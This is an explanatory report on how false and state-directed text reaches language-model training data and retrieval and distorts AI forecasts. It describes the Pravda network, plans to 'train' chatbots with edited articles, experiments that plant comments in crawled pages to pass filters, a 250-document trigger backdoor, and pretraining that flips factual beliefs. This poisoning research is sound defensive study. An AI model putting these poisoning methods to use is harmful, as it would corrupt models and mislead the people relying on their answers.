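# False and manipulated training data and the reliability of language-model forecasts

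## Training data, retrieved news and how a language model makes a forecast

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a body of text that developers take mostly from the open web. They often get this text through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. People now also use language models for forecasting. Someone asks how likely a ceasefire is to hold until March, or how likely a central bank is to cut its rate, and a system built around a language model searches the news and returns a probability.

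The web contains misinformation, which is false or misleading content of any origin. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose. Governments also run news outlets and control their editorial line, and these state-controlled media mix accurate and slanted reporting. All of this can end up in a training corpus or among the articles a forecasting system retrieves, and the person who receives the final probability may see no sign of it.

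The problem is most serious in intelligence work, where some errors are harder to detect than others. An analyst who asks for a summary of open sources (newspapers, broadcasts, social media posts) can check it against the originals. Estimating a fact in a conflict, such as how many people a strike killed or which side holds a town, is harder to check, because the parties publish rival figures and there may be no neutral one. A judgement of how likely an event is cannot be checked until the date in question has passed. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) lists threat assessment and conflict prediction among military uses of forecasting, though the system it describes comes from the investment firm Bridgewater. Human forecasting companies use language models too. In *Not So Fast*, a July 2026 post, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts to public and private clients, describes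 using AI at stages from drafting questions to writing reports, with people always involved in client work.

### How text gets into an answer

Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining. Developers run the training corpus through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the words that come next in the text a little more probable. The corpus ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Alur and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 model, for which the company lists a cutoff of 31 May 2024, so o3's weights hold no record of events after that day.

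Developers can move a model's training cutoff forward with continued pretraining, which repeats the pretraining procedure on an existing model with new documents. Researchers also use it in experiments, where they train a model on documents that contain a known falsehood and measure what changes. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples and mainly teaches a model how to answer. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on another model's written forecasts that had beaten the human crowd's, so that it would learn the reasoning in them.

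When a question comes in, retrieval software searches for documents and puts them, or summaries of them, into the model's context, which is the text the model works from as it writes its answer. The model's weights don't change. Information about anything that happened after the training cutoff has to reach the model through retrieval.

A falsehood is much easier to get rid of in one place than in the other. A retrieved article has an address. An operator who learns that a site publishes fabrications can exclude the site, and the next forecast runs without it. Alur and colleagues did exactly this for another purpose: they wanted forecasts free of betting odds, so they blocked the web domains of the largest prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. A falsehood in the weights has no address. It sits in the same numbers that encode everything else the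 model learned, and taking the original page off the web changes nothing. Developers have to retrain the model or train it further, then test whether the false belief has gone. ("Belief" means here a measurable preference for one factual statement over a competing one, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

Blocking requires someone to know what to block, and models are poor at identifying it. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked models whether passages were fabricated. The models labeled the fabrications as fabricated, but also nearly half of the genuine news. This happens because the weights contain nothing to compare a report with if the event would have taken place after the training cutoff.

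What a model learned in training could also affect which news it retrieves. In most forecasting systems, a language model also writes the search queries and decides which articles are relevant, so a false belief in its weights could lead it to miss articles that might have corrected that belief.

### From a question to a probability

Halawi and colleagues built the pipeline that Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, treat as representative of deployed systems. It starts from a question with a definite answer, such as whether SpaceX's Starship rocket will achieve liftoff before 1 May 2023, which is in the 2024 dataset. That question comes with a paragraph of background and a rule that the answer is yes only if the vehicle leaves the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April.

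The model first writes search queries. It tends to miss underlying considerations when it searches for the question as a whole, so Halawi and colleagues also had it split the question into parts. For an election, that means searching for campaign finances, economic indicators and geopolitical events as well as polls. News services return articles from before the forecast date. A cheaper model then rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and summarises the articles that remain after the system drops those with low scores. The best summaries go into the context of the forecasting model, which reasons in writing and ends with a probability.

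The model makes each forecast several times, because the same prompt gives different numbers on different runs. Halawi and colleagues combined the forecasts with a trimmed mean, an average that discounts the extremes. In the version that Lu and Zhang ran, the system searches with five queries plus the question itself and fetches the twenty articles closest in meaning. It scores them from 1 to 6 for relevance, keeps at most ten that score 4 or higher, and reports the median of five forecasts.

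No step in this sequence checks whether an article is true. The relevance score measures only whether it is on topic, so a fabricated article on the right topic will score well. Taking the median of five samples removes some of the random variation in the model's output, but all five samples start from the same summaries, so an error in the summaries carries through to the forecast.

Newer systems let the model control the search. In the AIA Forecaster, several agents research the question independently. Each is a separate run of a language model that chooses its queries based on what it has already found. Alur and colleagues first had a model weigh the agents' forecasts and combine them into one, but this did worse than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had success instead with a supervisor that looks for points on which the agents disagree and runs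 further searches to resolve them. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt the system from its published description with ten agents, each allowed six searches of five passages, so the agents can retrieve up to 300 passages, including repeats, before the supervisor starts. They also rebuilt a system from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which averages eight independent forecasts and has no supervisor.

The AIA Forecaster also adjusts its probabilities, because language models tend to give forecasts too close to 0.5. They may answer 0.6 where 0.85 would be right. Alur and colleagues correct for this with Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment that pushes probabilities away from 0.5. In its simplest form, it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant greater than one. With a constant of 2, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, so a forecast of 0.75 becomes 0.9. The adjustment improves accuracy on average,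 but it does not depend on the evidence behind a forecast, so it also raises a 0.75 based entirely on a false report to 0.9.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of questions is the average of their individual scores. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

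Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to each of ten events, and seven of them happen. Each of the seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total error, and each of the other three adds 0.7² = 0.49. The total is 2.10, and the Brier score is the average, 0.21. If a false report raises the forecast for one of the three non-events to 0.95, that question adds 0.90 instead of 0.49, and the Brier score rises to 0.25, which is no better than answering 0.5 to every question.

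The score also rewards honest forecasts. If the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². Its derivative with respect to *f* is 2(*f* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* = *p*.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The forecaster in the example was perfectly calibrated before the false report, since events given 70% happened 70% of the time, but could not tell which seven would happen. Because a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little, researchers report calibration alongside the Brier score, not in place of it.

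Access to current news makes forecasts considerably more accurate. Halawi and colleagues tested 14 models of the 2023 generation without search, and most had Brier scores of around 0.25 or worse. The best scored 0.208. Their full pipeline, which included search, scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the human crowd. With a stronger model, Alur and colleagues found that adding search alone cut the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085 on questions from prediction markets. Earlier studies had found no benefit from search, which Alur and colleagues attribute partly to crude search methods. A developer who switched retrieval off to avoid false news would therefore lose much of the model's accuracy.

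### Contamination, poisoning and ordinary error

Contamination means that a model's data contains text that should not be there. Researchers use the word both for false or manipulated content and for leakage, which is information from after the forecast date. For example, someone testing a system on old questions might ask, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. If the system's search returns a later article that mentions the price, the system can read the answer instead of forecasting it. False content tends to make forecasts worse, while leakage makes them look better than they are. A system can have both problems at once, and a good score on past questions may then hide its vulnerability to false news on live ones.

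False content is not always an attack. Data poisoning means placing text where a model will learn from it or retrieve it, in order to change what the model does. A reporter's honest mistake is not data poisoning, and neither is a state broadcaster's slanted report that was written for human viewers and collected by a web crawler, although the slanted report may have the same effect on the model's weights.

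Accurate news coverage can also mislead a model. Lu and Zhang ran small open models on 500 resolved questions with an archive of 17.4 million real news articles. Before they planted any false articles, the average forecast was 0.20 when the model had no articles and 0.46 when it had three to five. Only 15% of the events happened. For one model, retrieval worsened the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. A plausible reason is that journalists write about events that might happen soon and rarely report that nothing is going to happen. Some of the worst misses followed genuine stories that suggested the wrong outcome, such as one about a letter of apology from Ukraine's president Zelensky to Donald Trump. Lu and Zhang take this to mean that the model treats any evidence on the topic as strong.

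These models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models, and the AIA results show that a stronger system benefits from reading news. Telling the small model to consider base rates, and filtering its articles more strictly, halved the bias. But if ordinary articles can move a forecast this much, an experimenter who plants a false one has to subtract the effect of adding any relevant text before attributing the rest of the shift to the falsehood.

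### How good the forecasts are now

The main benchmark for language-model forecasts is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute created. Its questions cover only events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Half the questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates the other half from databases such as ACLED, which records armed conflict. ForecastBench compares models with a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Results now appear on a "Brier Index", which reverses the Brier score so that 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

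The gap between language models and superforecasters closed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, and a linear projection predicted parity in late 2026. By November 2025, the AIA Forecaster had matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's original question set, scoring 0.1076 to their 0.1110. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that when the institute opened the benchmark to outside teams, their entries took second and third place, behind the superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable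 from the superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above them on questions from prediction platforms.

Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, in which people worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. The objection is fair, and the institute had listed the age of the human data as a caveat and announced a new round for autumn 2026. The company also cited Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose professionals were said to lead the machines "by a large margin", but that evidence is out of date. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished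 ahead of every bot.

ForecastBench scores may partly reflect access to market prices rather than forecasting skill. On its prediction-platform questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that an entrant who simply submitted that price would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above guessing, and 68.1 with it.

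The AIA Forecaster relies less on market prices. With betting sites blocked and no price in its prompt, it scored 0.085 on a set of 76 market questions, where the market price alone scored 0.096 (lower is better). On a harder set from heavily traded markets, it did worse than the price, scoring 0.126 to the market's 0.111. Alur and colleagues urge caution about applying results obtained with prices to subjects that have none. Many questions an intelligence analyst faces have no market, so the forecast depends on the model's weights and the search results.

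Analysts also ask conditional questions, such as whether the government will fall if the sanctions pass. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that conditional questions remain an open problem. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that the models of the time were significantly worse at conditional questions, and in November 2026 the experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters on them.

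## How false and state-directed text gets into training corpora

Before a model learns from a web page, a crawler finds the page and saves a copy, an extraction program picks out the text, and filters remove duplicates, text in unwanted languages and text that looks like junk. Most pages don't get through. A false page has roughly the same chance of getting through as a true one of similar quality, because the standard filters measure the form of a text and don't check its claims.

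Early research on planting text in training data studied attacks on sources the attacker knew in advance. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 and 2024 that an attacker could buy expired web domains that public datasets still listed as sources, or could edit Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether text scattered across ordinary websites would also get into training data. By then, state influence operations were already publishing on such sites in very large volumes.

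### Websites made for crawlers

The best-documented operation is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish other outlets' material. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder in 2025, but the sites are still online. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), they translate articles from Russian state outlets such as TASS, RIA Novosti and RT, along with posts from Telegram channels, into more than eighty languages and publish them on more than 150 websites. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

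Software does most of the work. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*, which uses data from the Finnish company CheckFirst, describes articles going up at all hours of the day and night. The American Sunlight Project, a group that researches disinformation, estimated the output at 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year. In November 2025, ISD's *Link by link* (2025) put the total at more than 5.8 million since 2014, when the first version of the network appeared. (ISD is a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation.)

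These totals count the same story many times. On 3 February 2026, twenty of the sites reported that President Zelensky had told Belgium's prime minister by phone that the situation at the front was catastrophic. They all relied on a short item from Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station that rarely covers politics. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place. A crawler that visited all twenty sites would have saved twenty pages in several languages, all based on one doubtful report.

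Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* quotes the American Sunlight Project, which noted that the Pravda network's sites have no search function and are badly formatted. The group suspected that the operators were writing more for chatbots than for people. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark fits the group's suspicion, but cheap automated republishing would also suit an operation that only wanted to get around the EU's bans on RT and similar outlets. Auditors also disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's claims.

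Other websites help the network by linking to its articles, mostly without meaning to. ISD found 919 sites that did so between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% of those pages treated the article as a credible source, including pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Only 3% explained that the article came from a Russia-aligned operation. Search engines treat links as a sign of relevance, so even a page that links to an article to refute it makes the article easier to find.

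Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, 73 in all, provide more direct evidence of intent. The United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned the agency, a Moscow contractor, for spreading Kremlin disinformation. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, describe a plan for Germany in which the agency claimed 200,000 web pages and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. The agency also proposed an Armenian copy of Wikipedia with Russia-friendly passages in the most-read entries. European officials and researchers believed the files were genuine, and Bloomberg used internet address records to confirm that 42 websites in the screenshots had existed. However, the files are mainly plans and targets, and the agency has a reason to make its projects sound effective because its funding depends on Kremlin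 approval.

Israel is doing this as well as Russia. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports that an Israel-funded think tank publishes AI-written essays so that chatbots will pick them up, a technique marketers call generative engine optimization. According to *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026), Israel has spent $100 million or more since 2023 on influencing American opinion, including some on this kind of work. The essays are aimed at AI search, which is a form of retrieval, but they are on the open web, so crawlers that collect training data can copy them too.

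### From web page to training text

Common Crawl now releases a new crawl of around 2 billion pages about once a month. Its crawler saves the HTML code that a web server sends back but doesn't run the page's JavaScript, so the copy lacks any content that JavaScript would load in a reader's browser. Site owners also influence what the crawler takes, by stating which parts of a site crawlers may visit in a file called robots.txt and by listing the addresses of its pages in a sitemap. The Pravda network uses both to lead crawlers to its articles, while many other publishers use robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away.

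An extraction program then strips out menus and other boilerplate, and the filters run on the remaining text. Dolma 3's first set of rules drops documents that come from blocklisted addresses, are of unsuitable length, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. A language classifier keeps documents that it gives a probability above 0.65 of being in English. A quality classifier then scores each document, and the developers set a minimum score for each topic. Developers typically train such classifiers to favour text that resembles Wikipedia or educational material. An altered copy of a Wikipedia entry, like those the Social Design Agency planned, would therefore probably score well, although deduplication might remove it as a near-copy of the original.

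Deduplication is often only partial. The developers of FineWeb, another open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on fully deduplicated text performed worse. An article that stays online can therefore enter the corpus again with each new crawl. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports 79 million English state-media articles in FineWeb but only 21 million distinct ones, so the average article appears nearly four times. Deduplication also compares only wording, so it won't recognise the same story in two languages as a duplicate.

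### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted text survives this process. They studied reader comments, which let an outsider put text on a page that someone else owns. Their formula multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

Graf and colleagues measured three probabilities: that a page accepts outside text, that the text is still there after crawling and extraction, and that the document then passes the filters. They took pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and looked for comment sections. They edited only the saved copies of these pages, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers of their own, about 37 words long on average. They then ran the copies through the tools that Dolma 3's developers used.

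| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the documents, so the result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3.

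The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of a finished corpus. Filtering removes most crawled pages, so the planted documents would make up more than 0.13% of what remains, which strengthens the comparison. But the estimate is an upper limit for this method, because it assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has a comment section. It also counts documents rather than words, and a 37-word comment is much shorter than an encyclopedia article.

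The first probability is also generous, because only about 23% of the pages with comments in the study's survey of platforms accepted comments without an account. For an attacker who could not create accounts, the final figure would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. Moderators and spam filters would remove some of the remaining comments, but the saved copies don't show how many.

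Even so, an attacker may not need many documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 can be enough to give a model a hidden behaviour that appears when its input contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. At a rate of 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have comment sections, so an attacker who could identify such pages in advance would need far fewer attempts. The figure of 250 applies to triggers, however. A false claim with no trigger may need many more copies, because the model also learns from everything else the corpus contains on the subject.

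The filters score whole documents, so a comment survives if its host page does, and most comments are removed for reasons unrelated to what they say. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones (5.5%). When Graf and colleagues had a language model revise its comments over several rounds to get past the filters, survival did not improve significantly. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed on a page that scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

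Some developers also use a language model to paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose, which removes most conventional poison. In a test by Graf and colleagues, a trigger phrase survived paraphrasing in 6.7% of documents and a string of random characters in 1.2%. But a plain claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning. Paraphrasing is therefore less likely to remove an ordinary false statement than a trigger. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on comments making such claims, and the models came to favour the company that the comments praised.

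Advertisements fail at the second step, even though anyone can pay to have text appear on thousands of sites. A page with automated advertising contains an empty slot and JavaScript that runs an auction to fill it when a reader opens the page. Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, and Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million of these slots in its data. They then visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run JavaScript. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. About 6% contained readable text, none of it from an advertiser. The second probability is therefore zero, which makes the whole product zero however many advertisements someone buys.

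These figures come from one public set of filters. The large AI companies run their own crawlers and keep their filtering methods private, so their rates could be higher or lower.

### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

Graf and colleagues simulated an attack, while DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, looked for real propaganda. The lab searched Common Crawl for pages from known influence operations and then tested whether a model had learned them. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, because the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot can hide what the model has memorised. The researchers entered the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest.

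Common Crawl's entire archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site had published about 258,000 articles by April 2025, so the crawler had collected no more than a sixth of them. A single crawl contains 2 billion pages, or 50,000 for every Pravda article in the archive. DFRLab nevertheless expects this material to "almost certainly skew" what future models say about subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Its audit can't confirm this because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the lab could not test whether a model had learned them. The effect on later models will depend on how many of the pages pass the developers' filters and how much other text covers the same subjects.

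An older article from RT provided a better test. It appeared in January 2023 and repeated a Kremlin falsehood about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories, a subject with little reporting from outside Russia. Common Crawl captured it at least 17 times that year. Given the opening, Llama completed the article almost word for word, so it almost certainly trained on the text. The repeated captures probably helped. FineWeb draws on five crawls from 2023, so deduplication within each crawl would still leave about five copies, though Meta runs its own deduplication. Llama may also have learned the article from copies on other websites. The test doesn't show that the model treats the claim as true, since a base model will continue almost any text it is given.

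The result was the opposite for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its RRN website by the end of 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the articles. The lab takes this as evidence that a page can be in the crawl and still not reach the model. That may be right, but Llama could also have trained on the articles without memorising them, because models tend to recite text that appeared many times in their training data. A model's failure to complete an article is therefore only weak evidence that it did not train on it, although success is strong evidence that it did.

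Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. The text of its articles is missing from Common Crawl for the same technical reason as the advertisements. Its websites load articles with JavaScript, so Common Crawl saved the pages without them. The sites also host paid press releases, which don't need JavaScript, and some of those did reach Llama. The model reproduced almost verbatim a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War, which came out as President Biden attended the 2023 Summit for Democracy. PR Newswire also carried the release, so Llama may not have learned it from the Glassbridge copy.

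DFRLab warns that finding a text in Common Crawl does not prove that a model was trained on it, and that no one can reconstruct a model's training data exactly from its output. It considers the risk greatest for smaller developers, who rely more on public crawls and often filter them less.

### State media and the publishers who left

Li and colleagues examined text that had already passed the filters. They searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart for 1,183 web addresses of outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media by funding, ownership and editorial control. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

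State media make up little of the English corpus, and their share has fallen from 0.36% of pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. But the share of state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% by mid-2025. In 2013, independent public broadcasters supplied most of the rest.

Most of that change comes from the decline of independent outlets. Multiplying the shares shows that they fell from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Controlled outlets had made up even more in early 2017, nearly 0.4% of all pages, after their page counts more than doubled. The sharpest recent shift began in early 2024, when the controlled share of state media pages rose from 70% in the last crawl of 2023 to 81% in the next one. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling, because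 the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed much less.

A public broadcaster may have good reasons to block crawlers, but doing so increases the share of the remaining news that comes from governments that want crawlers to copy theirs. The size of this increase is unknown, because Li and colleagues did not measure state media as a share of all news, and private newspapers are not in the dataset. Developers can also license articles from publishers that block crawlers, and those articles would not appear in FineWeb.

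The category of controlled media includes Al Jazeera and the Voice of America as well as RT, and an outlet can be under government control and still report accurately. Li and colleagues also applied ratings from 2025 to every year. This most affects the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of the Voice of America, because State Media Monitor moved the agency from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%, so the trend does not depend on using the 2025 ratings.

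Averages over a whole corpus can hide much larger imbalances on particular subjects. Li and colleagues collected English articles from controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine, and found 215,984 from Russia and only 4,066 from Ukraine. They extracted factual statements from the articles and grouped them into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained statements from the Russian side alone. The gap was smaller in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones.

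State media also have a much larger share in languages with little text online. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. At least 58% of the state media pages in each of these languages come from controlled outlets. The share in Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters. State media account for only 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese pages because the corpus has so much other text in those languages.

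Changing the balance in a small language takes far less text. The Uyghur part of the corpus has about 166,000 pages, compared with 699 million in the Russian part. At the rate the American Sunlight Project estimated, the Pravda network publishes 166,000 articles in about 17 days, although it spreads them over many languages and most would never pass the filters.

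## How repeated falsehoods change what a model takes to be true

Once a page is in the corpus, training makes the model more likely to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) on that page, whether the sentence it belongs to is true or false.

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus explain why a dam collapsed. In 900 of them the words "the dam collapsed because of" continue with "shelling", which is the truth, and in 100 they continue with "neglect". Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next:

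loss = −0.9 log p(shelling) − 0.1 log p(neglect)

If the two probabilities add up to one, the loss is lowest when they are 0.9 and 0.1, which are the frequencies in the text. If a propaganda network then publishes the second version on 1,700 more pages and a developer collects them all, the counts become 900 and 1,800, and the best prediction becomes "neglect", with a probability of two thirds.

Besides counting claims, a real model learns which kinds of document make them, so it can expect "neglect" after the opening of a Pravda article and "shelling" elsewhere. False pages also reinforce each other only if they make the same claim. If the 1,800 pages were split evenly among eighteen false causes, each would appear on only 100 pages, and the true cause would still be the most common, with 900. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes an experiment that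 kept the frequency, format and surface quality of statements the same and varied only the structure of the errors. When the errors were consistent with one another, training did not filter them out. A network that republishes one story on twenty sites produces consistent errors like these.

### Belief as a difference in log-likelihood

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, define a model's belief about a question by comparing the probabilities it gives to a true answer and a false one:

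ΔLL = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

ΔLL is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and negative when the reverse holds. One of their questions asks for the capital of France and pairs Paris with Marseille. Say a model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Marseille 0.02. Their natural logarithms are −0.51 and −3.91, so ΔLL is 3.40, which makes Paris 30 times as likely as Marseille. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.40, ΔLL falls to −1.39, and Marseille becomes four times as likely as Paris.

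This measure can detect a change before it shows in the model's answers. A model whose preference for Paris has dropped from 30:1 to 2:1 will still usually answer "Paris", but much less additional false text would be enough to change its answer. The measure is biased towards short answers because each extra token multiplies the total by another probability below one. This matters little here, since most answers in the experiment are a single token.

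### Mixing true and false text in an update

Churina and colleagues used continued pretraining on four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold. They then produced thousands of short texts that stated the true or the false version in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums, social media or academic writing. The share of false texts in the added data was 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%.

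With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% was false, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The abstract gives a rate of over 55% when half or more of the text is false, but the results don't support that. At every level, about 25–35% of the answers matched neither version, so the models mostly moved from the right answer to the wrong one without becoming noticeably less certain.

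The result at 50% is the most informative. True and false texts were equally common in the added data, so the models' original pretraining should have determined which answer came out ahead. The correct answer did, but only by a little. Prior knowledge therefore protected these familiar facts less than one might expect.

A model's preferences stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then flipped abruptly. Under fully false training, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. At four texts per step, that is about 4,000 texts, or 77 per fact. Churina and colleagues equate this with 100,000 tokens, but their settings allow 1,024 tokens per step, so the true amount could be close to a million. Some of the abruptness may come from recording only which answer is ahead, because a ΔLL that falls steadily from 4 to −4 then looks like a sudden switch when it crosses zero.

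A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Churina and colleagues measured which answer each layer favoured and found the damage concentrated in layers 25 to 36 of the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model. They also copied the original model's internal state into the poisoned model, one layer at a time. At best, this restored the correct preference for 56.8% of the flipped answers, and it worked best in the late layers. The stronger result in late layers is partly expected, because a state copied from near the end of the original model already contains most of its answer. Switching off individual components of the model gave better evidence. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the components with the most influence on the answer were mostly in the later layers, though in the smallest model some were as early as the first layer.

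The experiment tested repetition under severe conditions. The added texts were all about the tested facts, whereas a real update would include millions of pages about other things. The training also damaged the models' overall performance, which the abstract describes as intact. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply, and after more than 1,000 steps the models often produced loops or fragments when asked to justify their false answers. A developer would notice a model in that state. The earlier checkpoints are more worrying because they gave the false answer and supported it with a coherent false explanation.

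The effect was also weaker across languages. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian of models trained on English falsehoods, correct answers also declined, but the models gave unclear answers more often than the planted one. A campaign that publishes in many languages would not need its falsehoods to carry over from one language to another.

### Training on text that says a claim is false

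Many web pages repeat a false claim in order to refute it. Fact-checkers quote the fabricated story, and news reports describe a hoax in detail before saying who was behind it. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that training on such pages can make a model believe the claim. When they trained a model on documents that presented fabricated claims and called them false, the model's rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%.

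When the model read the documents in its context, it used the warnings to identify the claims as false. The warnings failed only when the model was trained on the same documents.

The training objective offers a plausible explanation. A document might open with a sentence saying that the following report is fabricated and then give the report in full. The warning is a few words long, but the report may be several hundred, and training on each of those words makes the model more likely to produce the false story's details. The objective doesn't require the model to connect the warning to the report. This explanation fits the finding that models mostly learned correctly when the negation was part of the claim itself, as in "the minister did not resign", and not in a separate sentence before or after it. With the negation inside the claim, the model learns to predict a true statement.

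The result suggests that a model could learn a propaganda article's claims as true even if developers label the article unreliable in the corpus. Debunking pages raise the same problem, including those that link to Pravda articles to refute them. But the claims in this experiment were invented, so the models' training data contained little that contradicted them. With a real hoax, the data usually also includes ordinary reports of what actually happened.

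### How firmly a model holds a claim

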